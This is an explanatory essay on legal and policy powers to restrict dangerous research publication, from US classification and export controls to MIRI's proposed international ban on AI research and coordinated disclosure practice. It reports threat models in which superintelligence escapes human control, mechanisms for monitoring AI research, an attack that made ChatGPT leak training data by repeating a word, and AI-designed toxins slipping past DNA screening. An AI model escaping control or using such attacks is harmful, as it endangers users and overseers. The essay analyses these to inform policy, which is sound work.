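Classification mostly applies to the government's own information, which limits its use for keeping a dangerous paper secret. Under the executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. They cannot classify a new attack that a professor finds without government money or secret data. A company that works on the attack with the NSA has less freedom to publish, because the agency can classify its own contribution, which may be hard to separate from the company's.

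Patent secrecy orders can apply to private inventions. Under a 1951 law, officials can order an inventor to keep an invention secret for a year and can renew the order indefinitely. Anyone who disobeys faces up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. However, the government can impose an order only on someone who applies for a patent, so an AI researcher can avoid one by publishing without applying.

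Export controls are broader and cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Telling a foreign colleague about a controlled technology counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in an office in California. The Commerce Department, which administers most of the rules for civilian technology, exempts fundamental research if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, the researchers intend to publish it, and they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Information already public is also exempt. The policy behind the research exemption dates from 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible.

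Most AI papers, including those from companies, easily qualify for the exception. But a laboratory that agrees to keep a finding secret can lose it for as long as the agreement lasts, and may then need a licence to discuss the finding with its own foreign staff. A voluntary pause on publication can therefore bring a finding under tighter legal controls. The State Department has separate, stricter rules on arms, which it used in 2013 to make Defense Distributed, a Texas group, take down files for 3D-printed guns.

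Officials have also tried to control the export of AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of models that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the centrist think tank Third Way, says that the White House now controls model releases through executive orders and export control directives. A company that is barred from offering a model abroad can still publish a paper about it, but the paper is less useful if readers need the model to check or use the results.

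### Grants and security clearances

Governments have more freedom when they pay for the research. They can decline to fund a subject, as the 2026 biology policy does, and can set conditions on how researchers spend the money. But a condition that gives officials control over what researchers publish can still be unconstitutional. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University, which had refused a condition in a government contract to study an artificial heart device. The condition would have let officials block preliminary findings that might endanger public health or have "adverse effects" on the agency, so they could have suppressed research because it hurt the agency. The judge found the condition too vague and treated it as a prior restraint.

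A security clearance can restrict what an author publishes for much longer than a grant can. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had agreed to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over everything he earned from it, because he had broken his agreement and the agency's trust.

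Former officials still have to submit their work decades after leaving. Five of them argued that the system was vague, slow and open to abuse, but an appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021. The courts do not let the government use these agreements to suppress unclassified material, but the author has to wait while officials decide what is classified. The Freedman safeguards offer little help because the author agreed to the review.

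The NSA's reported proposal on clearances could restrict publication more than it appears to. If AI researchers needed clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, many would probably have to accept a lifelong duty to submit papers on related subjects for review. The government could delay any of those papers without showing that it was dangerous. For a cryptographer who later left for a university, the duty could cover much of their field.

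### When an official only asks

An official who can't order a company to hold back a paper can still ask it to do so. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

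In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and had hinted that she would overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

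The second of these is particularly important for AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI first released a set of models only to a small group of partners. It explained that the government had requested this, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A company that expects to need the government's approval for its next model has a strong reason to agree when the government asks it to hold back a paper.

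That doesn't prove the NSA coerced anyone. Companies may agree because they share the agency's fears. VandeHei reports that the White House promoted the joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic alongside a statement from the director of national intelligence praising cooperation. Accounts also differ on whether the agency gave an order or made a request. Democracy Now! says it "directed" the companies to limit their research, while Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, describes reports that it asked them to pause. A judge would need the exact wording, which outsiders don't have.

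An academic who lost access to an AI model would have an even harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. Anthropic says its own usage policy restricts codebreaking, so that policy could also explain why a codebreaking researcher lost access. An informal request is therefore the easiest way for officials to stop a paper and the hardest for the author to challenge.

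The table shows how far each power reaches if the author has no government funding.

| Power | Does it reach an AI paper written without government money? |
|---|---|
| Court injunction | Yes, if the government can justify a prior restraint |
| "Born secret" rule | Only if the paper contains restricted nuclear information |
| Classification | No, unless the work uses or becomes part of government information |
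| Patent secrecy order | Only if someone applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Rarely, if the authors intend to publish openly |
| Funding conditions | Not directly, though a university may apply them to all its staff |
| Security clearance | Yes, if an author has accepted a duty to submit related work |
| Informal request | Yes, if the author or employer agrees |

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems and models that companies sell or put into use. It exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Researchers therefore need no approval under the act to publish a paper. If a company also puts the model on the market, the company may have to document it and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce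 serious risks. Other laws can still apply. Europe's export rules also exempt basic research, but the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence for his flu paper.

China's government has much more direct control over publication. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and a 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", a vague category of information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed.

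The rules for security researchers are more specific. Since September 2021, anyone in China who finds a software flaw has generally had to wait for a fix before publishing it. They may not publish tools made to exploit the flaw or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. Makers must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Later in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package, and the company told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

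Some of these rules resemble good practice elsewhere, since most security researchers also wait for a fix before publishing. The reporting rule resembles the first look at new findings that the NSA reportedly wants, and carries the same risk that an agency will keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. The main difference is that an American researcher can take the government to court over a bad decision, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. But Chinese companies publish many AI papers and downloadable models, so the government evidently doesn't use its powers against most AI research.

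### What the American bills would review

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | What it would review | Who would do the checking |
|---|---|---|
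| FRONTIER Act | Companies' handling of risks from advanced models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, which would need approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Models before outside release or use within the company, against government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

None of these proposals has become law. Sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*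 (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" and quotes one sponsor as saying that they are still seeking advice on the text.

Hashim and colleagues describe no power to review papers in any of the three bills. The detailed July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, and defines deployment as making a model available to others, so a paper alone is neither a covered model nor a deployment. Researchers who published a covered model's weights with a paper would be deploying the model, but giving it to outsiders mainly so that they could evaluate it would not count as deployment.

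The July text also excludes some risks from information that people can already find elsewhere. If a model helps someone make a weapon by repeating a published method, that help doesn't count towards a "catastrophic risk". This is a sensible way to avoid blaming companies for information that is already public. But it means that publishing a dangerous method could reduce a company's legal exposure for a model that repeats it, and the bill contains no separate check on publication, which leaves that decision to others.

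The bills could still stop research before anyone writes it up. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version says the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension would prevent researchers from finishing experiments that depended on the model. The SAFE AI Act would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

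The July FRONTIER Act has some of the *Freedman* safeguards. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the company could then appeal to a federal court. Under *Freedman*, by contrast, the censor has to go to court. A court might accept the Act's procedure for a model, which it could treat more like a product than a publication, but it would be much less likely to accept it for a paper.

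The July version would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could give companies a reason to refuse informal demands about their models and insist on a written order that they can challenge. The rule covers only models, so it would not help a company if an official asked it to hold back a paper.

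## Should whole lines of AI research be restricted?

The three bills in Congress would control models. Some researchers want governments to go further and stop certain kinds of AI research everywhere, before there is a model to test or a paper to review. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out a detailed plan for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

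Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training an AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. People could keep using existing models, several of which exceed this limit. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10²² operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

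### Why limit research as well as chips?

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the largest legal training run would be as good after five years as a run 243 times larger today. Small groups of chips would become more dangerous too. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, but after four years of such progress they could train an equally capable one in nine days. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

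Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress. Inspectors tracking the average rate would have little warning of another such discovery.

Limits on chips would not stop most of this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, half the amount the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The original transformer experiments ran on a machine with less than a tenth of the power of one H100.

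However, Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not earlier failed attempts. The hardware that researchers use for such work has also roughly doubled each year, and if this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Chip limits might therefore slow future research more than they would have slowed past research.

MIRI's researchers have differed on whether a research ban is essential. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that research restrictions would be a helpful addition to strict limits on computing, but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. By November the same three had helped write the draft agreement, which treats the restrictions as necessary. Whether they are depends on how fast algorithms would improve if researchers could no longer test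 them in large training runs, which nobody has measured.

### What the agreement would ban

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

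The article permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if it does not make AI more capable in general. A new international body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work under monitoring, but would have to stop "prohibited" work. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent.

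Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data. Medical research is exempt, but the same method might improve chatbots. The researcher could ask the division whether the work is unrestricted, controlled or prohibited. The division could clarify the rule or propose changing it, but Article VIII of the draft sets no deadline for an answer and gives the researcher no appeal. By contrast, a government that questioned another's compliance would be entitled to an explanation within five days.

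At least at first, the United States and China would appoint the body's director-general, and either could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could widen the ban immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support classifying dangerous AI research but acknowledge that judges would treat this as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. An international agreement would not solve this, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution.

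### How inspectors could check

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check whether others are obeying such a ban.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; spying on known high-risk groups; spying to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
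| Declared high-risk organizations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; compliance statements signed by several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records that inspectors can request; tests for unexplained gains in AI models; secured workplaces |
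| Declared AI chips (5) | Checks for new training methods; checks on what people ask AI models to do; checks on training data; monitoring for banned experiments; limits on which models can run |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Before starting a project, researchers doing controlled work would register their plans with inspectors, who could use software to screen the plans quickly. The main purpose would be to prevent accidental violations. A team caught doing prohibited work also couldn't claim ignorance of the rules unless inspectors had wrongly approved its plan. But Scher admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

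When the project was finished, the team would submit its results for pre-publication review. The reviewers would ask whether the work was prohibited, not whether publishing it would do more harm than good. Many computer scientists share their code publicly while they work, but those doing controlled research would have to stop sharing theirs.

A secret team would not register its plans or submit its papers. Inspectors could still check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would keep the team from using its discoveries on the biggest monitored computers. The team would then need a large data center of its own. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and spies would be the best way to find hidden projects.

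Scher also expects most people to obey the law. Criminal penalties, social stigma and less investment might cut effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its former level, a figure Scher calls speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, the remaining researchers would need 10 to 100 years to make what is now one year's progress. The delay could be much shorter, because a government running a secret project would probably put its best people on it, and AI systems could do much of the work.

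AI systems make enforcement harder because they are easy to copy and harder to find than people. Inspectors could no longer rely on tracking a few thousand experts. But Scher argues that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Mark and Scher think American courts would not give a language model its own right to free speech. This is a good reply to the free speech objection when an AI system works alone, but when a scientist uses one, inspectors who read the system's work will also read the scientist's questions.

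### Objections to a research ban

The most obvious objection is that governments would have to watch researchers closely. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or who now work on related ones, and could track where they are employed. Scher's list adds lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Scher and colleagues point out that the group to be watched is fairly small. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They suggest that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would not protect researchers from that government. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

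It would also be hard to define what the ban covers. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a permitted application. A rule strict enough to stop such work, the most important kind of discovery, would also stop a lot of harmless research on translation. The draft also lets officials extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. The suspension of tuberculosis grants in 2025 showed how far officials can stretch a broad rule when they are afraid of missing something. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be narrow, but admit that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

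Setting that boundary would give two governments the power to decide what scientists everywhere in the coalition could study, and both governments have held back research that embarrassed them. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology would add little to what governments already control, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. But those treaties mostly restrict weapons and materials, not what a professor can teach. Scher and colleagues make a better argument, that leaving the research unrestricted could concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

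A ban could also stop research that would make AI safer. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that theoretical work on safety, such as MIRI's early work, achieved little before researchers had capable models to study. Under the draft, researchers could still study existing models. But a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable, so the division might have to ban it. Scher and colleagues reply that the more capable models might be uncontrollable, so building them to study safety would be an "irresponsible gamble".

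The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, shares many of MIRI's fears but prefers a different agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the parties would show each other all their AI research. Safety work could then continue on stronger models, and cheating would be harder to hide. But if the deal collapsed, every party would know the others' best methods.

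Cheating is a problem for either plan. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against a ban by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit it. A country that cheated by continuing its research while others stopped could gain a large lead. A ban on publication would slow the cheater too, because it could no longer read everyone else's new papers, but it might still be ahead.

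Scher and colleagues reply that coalition members could punish a cheater with sanctions and, as a last resort, stop it with cyberattacks or air strikes. They add that a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would gain nothing, because its own people would die too. This would deter a country only if its leaders believed it. A leader who expects superintelligence to obey orders has a strong reason to cheat, and the threat of air strikes could then start a war.

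### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the dispute is about factual questions that people could investigate further, such as whether inspectors can find small data centers and whether safety researchers need stronger models. Governments could test the first by hiding chips and asking inspectors to find them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) casts doubt on whether restrictions would work politically, because plans for an international AI agency face some of the same obstacles as past plans to control atomic energy. It suggests that steering AI development might be easier for governments than restricting what AI can do, and that joint safety research could succeed even if other efforts fail.

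The most important factual question is how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify the agreement. The blocking rule supports them if the only possible downside is lost research, because extinction would be so great a harm. But *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a 2025 critique of the book's proposal to ban AI development and the publication of AI research, points out that anyone who puts the risk between 10% and 90% should worry about a ban making things worse. For example, a ban might push research into secret military projects that take less care. Extinction would then be possible with or without the ban, so its severity would no longer favor either side, and people would have to judge whether the ban makes extinction less likely, and by how much.

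Even if everyone agreed on that, they could still disagree about values. Suppose an agreement would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, but would also delay new medicines and give China a veto over which AI research Americans can do. Some people would accept this immediately, and others would think the reduction too small to justify the delay and the veto. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, explicitly separates reasons to think the plan would fail at its own goals from reasons to think it would destroy things the critic cares about. Better inspections could answer the first kind of objection but not the second.

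*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is substantial support for the goal, but the polling doesn't show how many of them would let foreign officials question American scientists to achieve it.

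## What can be done short of blocking a paper?

Most dangerous papers contain a lot that is safe to publish, so a reviewer can often prevent harm without blocking the paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choices into what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that researchers already make such choices for ordinary reasons, since few laboratories publish everything needed to run their systems. The table lists five options, starting with the mildest.

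| What the publisher does | Danger it reduces | What it costs other scientists | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a warning | Careless misuse | Almost nothing | An employer plays down an unwelcome finding |
| Delays the paper | Attacks before defenders have a fix | Lost time and duplicated work | A company keeps extending the delay |
| Leaves out the method | Misuse by people who can't fill the gap | They can't check the result or build on it | An author hides weak evidence, or a company hides a method from rivals |
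| Gives the method to approved users | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Applications, agreements and waiting | The gatekeeper turns away critics |
| Announces only that a result exists | Most direct misuse | They learn almost nothing | Someone takes credit or spreads alarm without evidence |

### Adding a warning

In 2017 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University reported that software could often tell gay people from straight people by their photographs. Hagendorff cites this work as an example of high-stakes machine learning research. Kosinski and Wang said they had hesitated to publish, but went ahead because companies and governments could already get the same tools and because they wanted to warn people of the danger.

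A warning that face recognition could be used to identify gay people could lead legislators to restrict it. But a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality can't change his face, and a warning won't deter a government that wants to find him. Warnings work better when the people at risk can protect themselves, for example by changing a setting on a router. A warning can also stop an engineer from carelessly using an unreliable model in a hospital.

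Some developers turn the warning into a legal condition. BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, has a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The licence gives the developers grounds to sue a company that ignores its terms, but it does little against anonymous criminals.

### Delaying with a fixed deadline

Software security researchers have the most experience with delaying publication. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and usually set a fixed deadline for a fix, commonly 90 days from the report. They publish the details when the fix is released or soon afterwards, or once the deadline passes without one.

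Researchers adopted deadlines because private reports alone often failed to get flaws fixed. In the 1990s some software makers ignored these reports for months, and some researchers responded by publishing flaws without notice. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has set a 90-day deadline since 2014. Since 2021, when a maker fixes a flaw in time, the team has usually waited another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and makers work together, normally allows 45 days.

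The deadline protects the researcher, because the maker can't delay publication forever by promising a fix. It also protects the maker by giving it a fixed period of secrecy, so neither has to decide whether the other is acting in good faith.

Suppose a maker needs 120 days to fix a flaw if it hurries, but would take 200 days if nobody pressed it. Attackers would find the flaw themselves after 150 days. If the researcher waits for the fix before publishing, users are exposed for 50 days. If the researcher sets a 90-day deadline for publication, the maker hurries and users are exposed for only 30. But if the maker would have hurried anyway, it would have finished before the attackers found the flaw, so the deadline only adds 30 days of exposure.

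In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month, Google began allowing up to 14 days past its deadline when a fix was nearly ready. Project Zero later reported that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped, but vendors had also become better at fixing flaws in general.

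### When nobody can patch the flaw

A flaw in an AI model's behavior can be much harder to fix than one in ordinary software. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would sometimes reveal text from its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. The researchers distinguished between blocking one attack and fixing the underlying weakness, because a company can easily block that request, but the text remains in the model's parameters and another request might bring it out.

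The problem is even harder for makers of downloadable models, who can release a safer version but can't make people delete the old one. A private warning still gives companies that use the model time to add filters or switch to another model. Delaying publication beyond that point mainly keeps customers from learning about a risk they will continue to face.

When researchers find an attack on a mathematical problem, there is no maker to notify. When Anthropic found an attack on lattice problems, a few weeks of private discussion were enough because no system in use was at risk. If an attack threatens a cipher that millions of systems use, the owners of those systems have to replace it, which can take years.

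The history of SHA-1 shows how early publication can give people time to respond to a weakness. SHA-1 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which people used to check that nobody had altered it. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published a theoretical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. It still took too much computing power to carry out, but it gave everyone a reason to start replacing SHA-1. By the time researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced such a pair in February 2017, the main web browsers were already dropping it.

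Those researchers published the two files and a paper immediately, but said they would hold back their code for 90 days. Within days, other people had built tools that reused part of the published files to make new pairs. A reviewer who wants a method left out therefore has to check whether readers could get it from the result.

Owners of vulnerable systems may have much less time to deal with the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. A 90-day deadline would be too short for most banks to replace their encryption. But if the companies waited until 2035, when NIST plans to ban the older algorithms from federal systems, outsiders could not check the claims for about nine years. The companies could instead first confirm which algorithm is affected and how badly, then publish the method once browsers, banks and messaging apps have switched to another algorithm.

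### Two court cases about leaving out the method

Chips in plastic cards and car keys are also hard to patch, and two companies went to court to stop researchers from publishing flaws in them. The first case concerned the Mifare Classic, a chip in more than a billion cards, including public transport passes in London and the Netherlands. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that they could copy such cards. They had worked out the chip's secret cipher by studying the chip and its communication with card readers. The university told the Dutch government and NXP, the chip's maker, and the researchers planned to present the details at a conference in October.

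NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper, but in July the court refused, citing the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. It reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from selling a flawed chip, not from an article describing the flaws. The researchers published on schedule, about seven months after their warning.

Five years later, two researchers from Radboud and one from the University of Birmingham found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that uses a chip in the key to stop thieves from starting a car. Volkswagen used it in many models. The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to publish the following August. But according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2013), Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013, so it had less than three months to respond.

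Volkswagen sued in London, and on 25 June Mr Justice Birss issued an interim injunction. According to Communications of the ACM, he recognized the value of academic free speech but also "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* reports that Birmingham researcher Flavio Garcia turned down an offer to publish without the codes. He argued that the public had a right to see weaknesses in the systems it relies on.

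The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed but would "defer publication" (Satter, 2013, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*). The authors withdrew the paper, and the USENIX Association, which runs the conference, published it two years later (King and Henderson, 2015, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*). The authors had removed one sentence after negotiations with Volkswagen.

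Both courts had to apply the same convention on human rights, but how the researchers obtained the cipher mattered a lot. The Nijmegen team had worked it out from the chip, while the Megamos team had extracted it from a program sold on the internet. Birss thought the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly, so Volkswagen was likely to win at trial for breach of confidence. He also dismissed the team's claim of responsible disclosure as self-justification.

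The Dutch court's decision seems better for security in the long run. If a company can stop a paper by showing that its product is dangerously weak, the companies with the worst products will have the strongest cases. *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, from Princeton's CITP, calls the injunction a blow to progress in vehicle security and to academic freedom. But Birss had a real danger to consider, because drivers couldn't fix the flaw by downloading an update.

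We don't know whether the injunction prevented any thefts. The program had been on sale since 2009, so skilled thieves could already have extracted the cipher, though they would have had to find the weaknesses themselves. The two-year delay may also have been unnecessary. If removing one sentence was enough to reach an agreement with Volkswagen in 2015, a similar cut might have been enough in 2013.

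### Giving the method to approved users

A study of AI and DNA orders separated the result from the method more fully than any of these cases did. Companies that make DNA for scientists use software to check whether an order could produce something dangerous. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, used freely available AI tools to design thousands of versions of the poison ricin that might still be toxic. Nearly all of them passed the checks at two large DNA companies.

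Horvitz showed the findings to a White House biosecurity official at a workshop that month. The official advised him not to distribute them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers then worked with the affected companies in private, an approach borrowed from software security. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening tools had a first fix within a week or two.

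A fix for ricin might not work for other proteins, so the researchers spent months on a larger test. They started with 62 controlled toxins and ten proteins from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says they generated about 76,000 designs, entirely on computers, and ran them through the screening software. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones.

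Detection varied widely between tools. Before the fix, one tool flagged about 23% of the rewritten versions (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). After most suppliers updated their software, average detection was 72%, but that average includes many designs that probably wouldn't work. Among the designs most likely to keep their original function, the updated tools missed only about 3%.

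These figures show how often the software recognized a design, not how dangerous the design was. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues note that the severity of the flaw remained unclear because nobody had made the proteins. They later tested harmless proteins in the laboratory, and the results suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to get a working toxin past the updated software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated software held up in a further test, but they expect it to become less effective as design tools improve.

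Attempts to order dangerous DNA also seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the companies in the study, says in an interview that the company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). But a single successful order for a dangerous enough virus could be catastrophic.

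In July 2024 the researchers told the members of an industry group of DNA companies about the flaw and the fix. Everyone needed the warning at about the same time because a flaw in one company's screening software often affects its competitors' too, which is less common in ordinary software (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026, *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*).

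Deciding what to publish took much longer than the fix. Some advisers wanted full openness and others wanted to share nothing. The researchers posted a cautious version in December 2024. *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, The Tech reports. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because the researchers were trying to stop criminals from reproducing the work. The journal published the study on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the discovery. By then the fix had been widely available for more than a year, so the last part of the delay probably did little for security. Meanwhile, outsiders who wanted to design better screening had to work without the details.

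The solution was structured access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls the sensitive material. For each item, the authors asked how much it would help an attacker who could already download the same AI tools. They decided that much of what they had cut from the 2024 version would add little risk, and restored it. They put the rest in three tiers:

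1. the rewritten protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the software had caught
3. the code.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, anyone who wants this material has to tell a committee of biosecurity experts who they are, who they work for and why they want it. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Under the rules, IBBIS may release material when the risk has passed, and another organization takes over if IBBIS closes.

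### Who can be refused, and can they appeal?

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says in the podcast that most people with a good reason should be able to get the data. The committee looks for reasons to exclude someone rather than making everyone prove they are exceptional. Applicants without a recognizable institution have to explain why they don't have one. The committee gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, and they can reply if they disagree.

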